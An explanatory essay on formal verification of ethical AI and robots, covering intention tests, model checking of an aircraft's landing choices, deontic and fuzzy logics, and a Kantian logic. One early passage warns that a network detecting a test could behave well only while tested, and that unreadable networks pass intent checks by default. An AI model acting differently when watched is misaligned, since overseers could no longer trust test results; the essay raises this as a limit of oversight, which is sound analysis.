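*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) takes another approach, defining intention in a way that a tester can apply without asking the machine. Simplified, the definition is that an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing them in advance would make some other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose, and no smaller set would be enough. This distinguishes the two cars. Suppose hitting a person counts as −10 for both, while killing a dog counts as −1 for the first car and +1 for the second.

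- **First car.** Hitting the dog is worth −1. If somebody guaranteed the person's safety, steering the other way would be worth 0, which is better. The person's safety is enough by itself, so the car does not intend the dog's death.
- **Second car.** Hitting the dog is worth +1. Guaranteeing the person's safety makes the other way worth 0, which is still worse. Only guaranteeing the dog's death as well brings it up to +1. The car therefore intends both the person's safety and the dog's death.

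This works in theory because the utilities are known. Nobody writes them down for a trained network, so a tester has to infer them by changing the situation and observing what it does. If the second car drove past dogs that were about to die anyway but swerved to hit the others, that would be strong evidence of its utilities.

Such tests rely on the machine behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. If a network can detect that it is being tested, its good behavior in the test may not show what it would do elsewhere.

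An agent passes F3b if the checker can't prove that the agent intends harm. An unreadable network therefore passes by default, because the checker has no information about its intentions. The gray-box requirement prevents this only if the checker treats missing information as a failure.

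## How can a machine be checked against an ethical standard?

Suppose the overseers of the rescue robot want to be sure that it won't hurt bystanders, and give it a written principle: never push a person. Three different things can still go wrong:

- The program may not follow the principle, because it has a bug.
- The principle may not capture the standard. The robot could obey it and still drop a beam on somebody.
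- The robot's picture of the world may be wrong. In thick dust, its camera could miss a child.

A proof about the program can rule out only a bug in how it follows its principle. Dennis and Fisher similarly distinguish verification (did the developers build the system correctly?) from validation (did they build the correct system?). Their smart home applied its version of double effect exactly as written and left people in a burning house. A valid proof that the program followed its principle would not have helped the people inside.

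### Checking every possible run

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls model checking the most popular kind of formal verification. The user describes the system as a set of states with possible steps between them, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach and looks for a violation. The formula is usually in temporal logic, which has operators such as □ ("always from now on") and ◇ ("at some time from now on").

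For example, let the rescue robot's arm be either idle or lifting, and the space around it either clear or occupied. The program starts a lift only when the space is clear, and people can come and go at any time. The requirement is □(lifting → clear). The model checker finds this run:

1. The arm is idle and the space is clear.
2. The arm is lifting and the space is clear.
3. The arm is lifting and the space is occupied, because somebody has walked up.

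The last state breaks the requirement, so the checker reports the run as a counterexample. Ordinary tests would miss this fault unless someone happened to approach during a lift. If the programmers add a rule that the arm stops the moment anyone comes near, the last state becomes unreachable and the requirement holds in every run. But the model now assumes that the arm can stop instantly and that the sensors never miss anyone.

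The main practical limit is the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double it, so 20 facts allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion. A theorem prover such as ShadowProver searches for a proof instead of listing states, but that search may never end.

### The least bad place to land

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses model checking on a program that chooses among bad options. Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, explains how such a program chooses for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of aviation. If no plan applies, or the plan it tried has failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner lists the ranked ethical concerns that each new plan might violate. The aircraft compares the plans'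 most serious violations first and considers lesser ones only to break ties.

In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

| Plan | Concerns it may violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
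| Land on an empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft lands on the road. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but the field also violates a concern at rank 3.

The group ran the model checker on another scenario, in which a second aircraft approaches head-on. The rules say to turn right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the right-turn rule, a return to base, which risks a collision, and an emergency landing, which risks a collision and also endangers objects on the ground. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. One of them was

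□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where B means that the aircraft's program believes something and φ₄ is the concern about hitting another aircraft. In words, whenever the program believes that its chosen plan risks a collision, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried does too.

The four properties don't quite guarantee the best choice. If the aircraft tried the emergency landing before the return to base, all four would still hold, because both plans risk a collision. Dennis and colleagues say further properties of the same kind could close such gaps.

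The 2016 paper also addressed validation. Dennis and Fisher recount that the group ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The group then checked every combination of available landing sites to confirm that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. This tests whether the ranking leads to behavior that people want, at least for the sites included in the check.

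The 2016 paper guarantees that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the earlier work, programmers wrote the plans and their possible violations by hand. If they had failed to list people on the road, the aircraft could have landed on them without violating any proven property. The ranking also ignores the degree of a violation, so a small risk of bruising one person counts as worse than certain damage to a power line that supplies a hospital.

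Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to Winfield's consequence engine. Dennis and Fisher describe a later check of a robot that ranked its tasks by Asimov's laws. For each pair of tasks, the checker considered three possible results under each law, since either task could be better or the two could tie. Three tasks and three laws give nine comparisons and up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The check showed that the robot broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. A robot that passes this check would still walk into a furnace if a bored owner ordered it to, because Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-preservation.

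### Duties that last

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine the operators for obligation and time. In their semantics, O(φ) is true at a given time if φ holds in every world that is ideal by the standards of that time. The order of the operators therefore matters. Let g stand for "the insurer uses gender to set prices":

- O(□¬g) means that today's standards require the insurer never to use gender, now or later.
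- □O(¬g) means that the standards of every future time will forbid it.

If a legislature allows the practice next year, the second formula is false today, but the first may still be true.

Priya and Rao wrote fairness and explainability requirements in this logic and applied them to COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and to a program that predicts loan approvals. Using an automated theorem prover, they found that both systems satisfied some of the requirements but violated others about fairness and non-discrimination. Their method also produces counterexamples, which developers can use to locate problems.

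One of Priya and Rao's sample requirements forbids a system to consider sensitive features in its predictions. A lender could satisfy it by deleting gender from its data and still disadvantage women by using data on job titles or shopping habits. Its program would follow a written principle that fails to capture fairness. Priya and Rao acknowledge that formalization may leave out human judgment and the complexity of situations, and they want it to support ethical reasoning rather than replace it.

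Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, sort a system's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden ones and automatically build a model from them. They then query the model in computation tree logic, a temporal logic for futures that branch. For a drone that delivers medicine, two useful queries would be:

- AG ¬forbidden. On every possible future, the drone never performs a forbidden action.
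- AG EF delivered. Whatever has happened so far, there is still some future in which the medicine arrives.

A drone that never takes off passes the first query but fails the second. Ghosh and Smith built a prototype and ran experiments with it. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reports that their later work extended the approach to changing surroundings and several agents, with an autonomous drone as the case study.

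### A patient refuses medicine

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check a decision model in which facts can be partly true. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try now. It first uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of harm. One rule is that if severity is high and mental condition is bad, risk is high. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1.

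Dyoub and Lisi translate these rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram with circles for facts and bars for rules. When a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule fires and puts a token on its conclusion. Following all possible firings reveals missing links, contradictions, circular rules and duplicates. The original patient model had twelve rules after its compound rules were split into simple ones, and it passed this check.

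A consistent set of rules can still omit something morally important. When the original model was compared with a reference model built with experts, it was found to leave out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the experts also wanted the robot to consider.

After adding the missing factor and rule, they tested two numerical cases. A conclusion's degree of truth is the lowest degree among its conditions, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor. In the first case, severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. With a certainty factor of 0.9, high risk gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which exceeds the required 0.70. In the second case, "try again later" gets only 0.64, so the model fails that case.

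In the second case, the fault seems to lie in the standard rather than the model. The robot has to apply two rules in a row, each with a certainty factor of 0.8, so even completely certain inputs would give only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. (The published calculation for the actual inputs leaves out the second factor, and including it gives 0.51.) The experts' reference model has the same factors, so no patient could meet its requirement of more than 0.70. Somebody has to check the standard for consistency before using it to judge a robot.

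### Checking values during training

In October 2026, Drechsler and Plump proposed using formal ethical properties in an AI's development from the start, instead of adding them to a finished system. They build on Alan Turing's suggestion of educating a childlike machine rather than programming an adult one.

A small program written in C compares possible actions. Each ethical property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program counts each action's violations, starting at the highest priority, and prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where they differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program prefers lying because the truth would endanger a life, so nobody has to write an exception to truthfulness. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its ethics don't settle the matter, so that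 a person can decide.

However, each property is either violated or not, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a hundred. Suppose the robot can save all but one of a hundred people by lying, or tell the truth and endanger them all. The two options tie on protecting life, so the program chooses to tell the truth. Strict rules cause a different problem, because the program compares violations of them before anything else. In the example ranking, non-discrimination is strict but protecting life is not, so the program would let somebody die rather than save them by a discriminatory method. Drechsler and Plump present their ranking only as an illustration, but these results show that even a short list needs a lot of testing.

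Drechsler and Plump suggest that the program could be used in training to generate examples of good and bad choices, filter actions, or turn undecided cases into harder lessons. Developers could also add the properties to the training objective, but Drechsler and Plump concede that it is hard to keep rules strict there. A rule that becomes a penalty can be outweighed, like the border guard's resistance to bribes.

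*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* connects logic with learning through two algorithms. One checks whether an agent's learned policy gives it the right obligations, and the other modifies the policy to fit them.

The case studies differ in how much of each method was actually running:

| Work | What ran | What was missing or only planned |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | model checking of the aircraft's choices | a general planner to supply the options |
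| Priya and Rao | a theorem prover on two prediction systems | applications to language models |
| Ghosh and Smith | a prototype with model checking | use in a certified system |
| Dyoub and Lisi | the risk module, in Python | the full decision system and automatic checking tools |
| Drechsler and Plump | the program that compares actions | any use of it in training |

### After deployment

A robot that learns may no longer match the model that its developers checked. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that such agents must also check themselves while they run, because new knowledge can lead them to new goals. Each check can specify events that trigger it, a condition that should then hold, and a repair if it doesn't. For example, a care robot that records a patient's voice should delete the recording within an hour. If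 it doesn't, it should stop recording and alert the staff. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest that a robot that adapts to its user's values could retest itself on standard scenarios and report when the user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

Running checks on real hardware can also expose errors in the model of the world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. The requirements had looked satisfactory in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed hardware limitations. A monitor also depends on sensors, so if the rescue robot's camera misses a child, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss the child too.

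### Experts' rules and experts' answers

Most of these standards came from experts. A retired air force navigator and a private pilot helped develop the aircraft scenarios. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) took its requirements from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, the research literature and the EU's AI Act, then compiled them into logical constraints. People can inspect and dispute such a list, but it covers only what its writers thought of.

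The ethical Turing test, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleagues advocate, checks a machine against experts' answers instead of their rules. The machine and an ethicist respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The test works even for a neural network that fails the gray-box requirement, because nobody has to read the network's intentions.

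A pass mark treats all mistakes alike. A robot could match the ethicist on 95 of 100 dilemmas and push a bystander under a beam in the other five. Even a perfect score is limited evidence. A robot that gives the wrong answer 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 randomly chosen dilemmas right, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. Ethicists also disagree, so a robot that passes when judged by one may fail when judged by another. The test is better for finding that a list of rules is wrong than for certifying a robot.

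### Kant's universal law as a program

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid lists of moral rules. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that one should act only on a maxim that one can also will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this act for this purpose". Olson uses an interpretation on which a maxim is permissible only if the act would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. The logic's test has three steps:

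1. The agent wills that everyone with the purpose does the act.
2. The agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is forbidden.

Olson applies this to an agent called Karli in three cases:

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Promise falsely to repay Jan, to get money for travel | Somebody else wants travel money. Promises bring money only if people believe them, and people believe them only if nobody makes false ones. | Nobody believes promises, so hers gets her no money. |
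| Murder the other candidate, to get a job and keep it | Somebody else wants the job instead of her. Murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer. | Somebody murders her, so she doesn't keep the job. |
| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without some help. | She is dead, but only the living can will anything. |

The logic forbids all three maxims, and the third result also implies that Karli must help somebody at some time. None of the background facts is about right or wrong. The logic has only one built-in moral principle, Kant's own, while a list needs far more. The logic also takes purposes into account. Olson says that if Karli were a surgeon, it would permit her to cut Jan with a knife to save Jan's life, without a special exception for surgery.

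The published rules don't deliver that verdict if the background facts mention that Jan has not yet been saved. Let M be the surgeon's maxim and s the statement that Jan is saved:

1. ¬s. This is a fact before the operation.
2. M → ¬s. This follows from line 1, because an "if-then" statement with a true second part is true.
3. If Karli wills M, she wills ¬s. One of the rules is that agents will whatever follows from what they will.
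4. M → s. Acting on a maxim includes doing the act, and the act brings about its purpose.
5. If Karli wills M, she wills s, by the same rule as in line 3.
6. Nobody can will both s and ¬s, so M leads to a contradiction and is forbidden.

The same argument would forbid any attempt to bring about something that isn't already true. Olson's hand-written proofs avoid this problem because they leave such facts out. Adding times, as DCEC does, would solve it, since "not saved today" doesn't contradict "saved tomorrow".

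The verdicts also depend heavily on the chosen facts. Suppose Karli murders Jan simply because she wants Jan dead. If everyone killed whomever they wanted dead, her act would still achieve its purpose. The test would forbid it only if somebody also wanted Karli dead, and that hardly seems to be what makes murder wrong. The fact about promises is too strong, because it implies that a single false promise would make everyone stop believing promises. Olson recognizes that people still believe promises despite occasional lies, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

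### What published standards ask for

Under the British guide BS 8611, revised in 2023, robot designers identify ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and overdependence on the robot, assess the risks, and look for ways to reduce them. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an international engineering association, sets out a process for identifying and ranking the values of the people a system will affect, then turning those values into requirements that developers can trace through the design. Other standards in the IEEE series are narrower. IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines testable levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators.

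Much of this guidance concerns what designers do, so a model of the robot would not contain it. One could still write some of it as formulas about the design documents. For example, the demand that every important value lead to a requirement could be

∀v (important(v) → ∃r (requirement(r) ∧ derived(r, v)))

A computer can check that each value has a requirement attached, but not that the requirement protects the value. A developer could attach "the robot has a privacy notice" to the value of privacy and still pass the check.

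Physical limits are much easier to state than ethical ones. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse where a monitor checked the distance between a robot and a human worker, using limits from standards for collaborative robots. If d is the smallest safe distance, the rule is □(distance ≥ d). "Never deceive the patient" has an equally short formula, □¬deceives, but somebody has to define "deceives" in terms of what the robot says and what the patient understands. Similarly, Drechsler and Plump concede that their program can reason from the statement that an assistant is manipulating a user, but can't determine whether that statement is true of a conversation.

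### If proofs become cheap

AI systems can now produce proofs far longer than anyone could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

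People could trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, as long as they trusted the checking program and confirmed that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before the proof existed. A proof that a robot is ethical would have no short, agreed statement to end with. If an AI can prove almost any true theorem about a robot's program, choosing which theorem to ask for becomes harder than proving it.

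Proof is still hard for some machines. A robot may have only seconds to find a proof, and Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary parts of a language model with current techniques. Part of that difficulty is that nobody knows how to define "endangers a person" in terms of a network's inputs and outputs.

AI could help write specifications too. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could turn policy documents into candidate formulas, software could check these for consistency, and human experts could approve them. But approval is a weak safeguard by itself, as the smart home case showed. The experts should also see what the formulas imply in many concrete cases, including cases chosen to expose errors.

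### Can moral judgment be codified?

Some philosophers think no specification could be good enough. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that however carefully somebody wrote down a virtuous person's outlook as rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. On this view, fixing the smart home and the truthful robot that endangers a hundred people would only reveal other mistakes.

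Exceptions can come from priorities among rules, as when the duty to protect life overrides the duty to be truthful. This avoids writing out many exceptions, but the priorities are rules too and can also give the wrong answer. Olson responds by formalizing a procedure instead of a list of rules. The procedure needs a description of the act, but Olson admits that choosing one may still take moral judgment. If Karli describes murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the logic may permit the murder.

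Hooker (2024), in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, proposes that people write ethical principles in a modal logic and that machine learning determine whether a particular case satisfies them. A network might learn to recognize deception from examples even if nobody can define it. This is a promising use of learning, but a proof about the principles doesn't cover the network's judgments about cases.

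Replacing logic with a trained network doesn't fully avoid the objection. The network also runs on a computer, so its behavior follows from a program, although people can't read that program as a set of moral principles. If no program can capture moral judgment, a trained network can't either. If the problem is only that no readable set of rules can capture it, a network might succeed, but nobody could prove that it met a readable standard.

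The objection is much weaker against limited guarantees. A hospital doesn't need a complete theory of virtue to require that its robot never switch off a patient's life support without a doctor's order. Developers can write this rule as a formula and check it in every state of a model. The robot might still be rude, unfair or careless, so the hospital would need other ways to judge the rest of its conduct. Even this rule could be wrong in some cases, for instance if a ventilator caught fire and no doctor was nearby.
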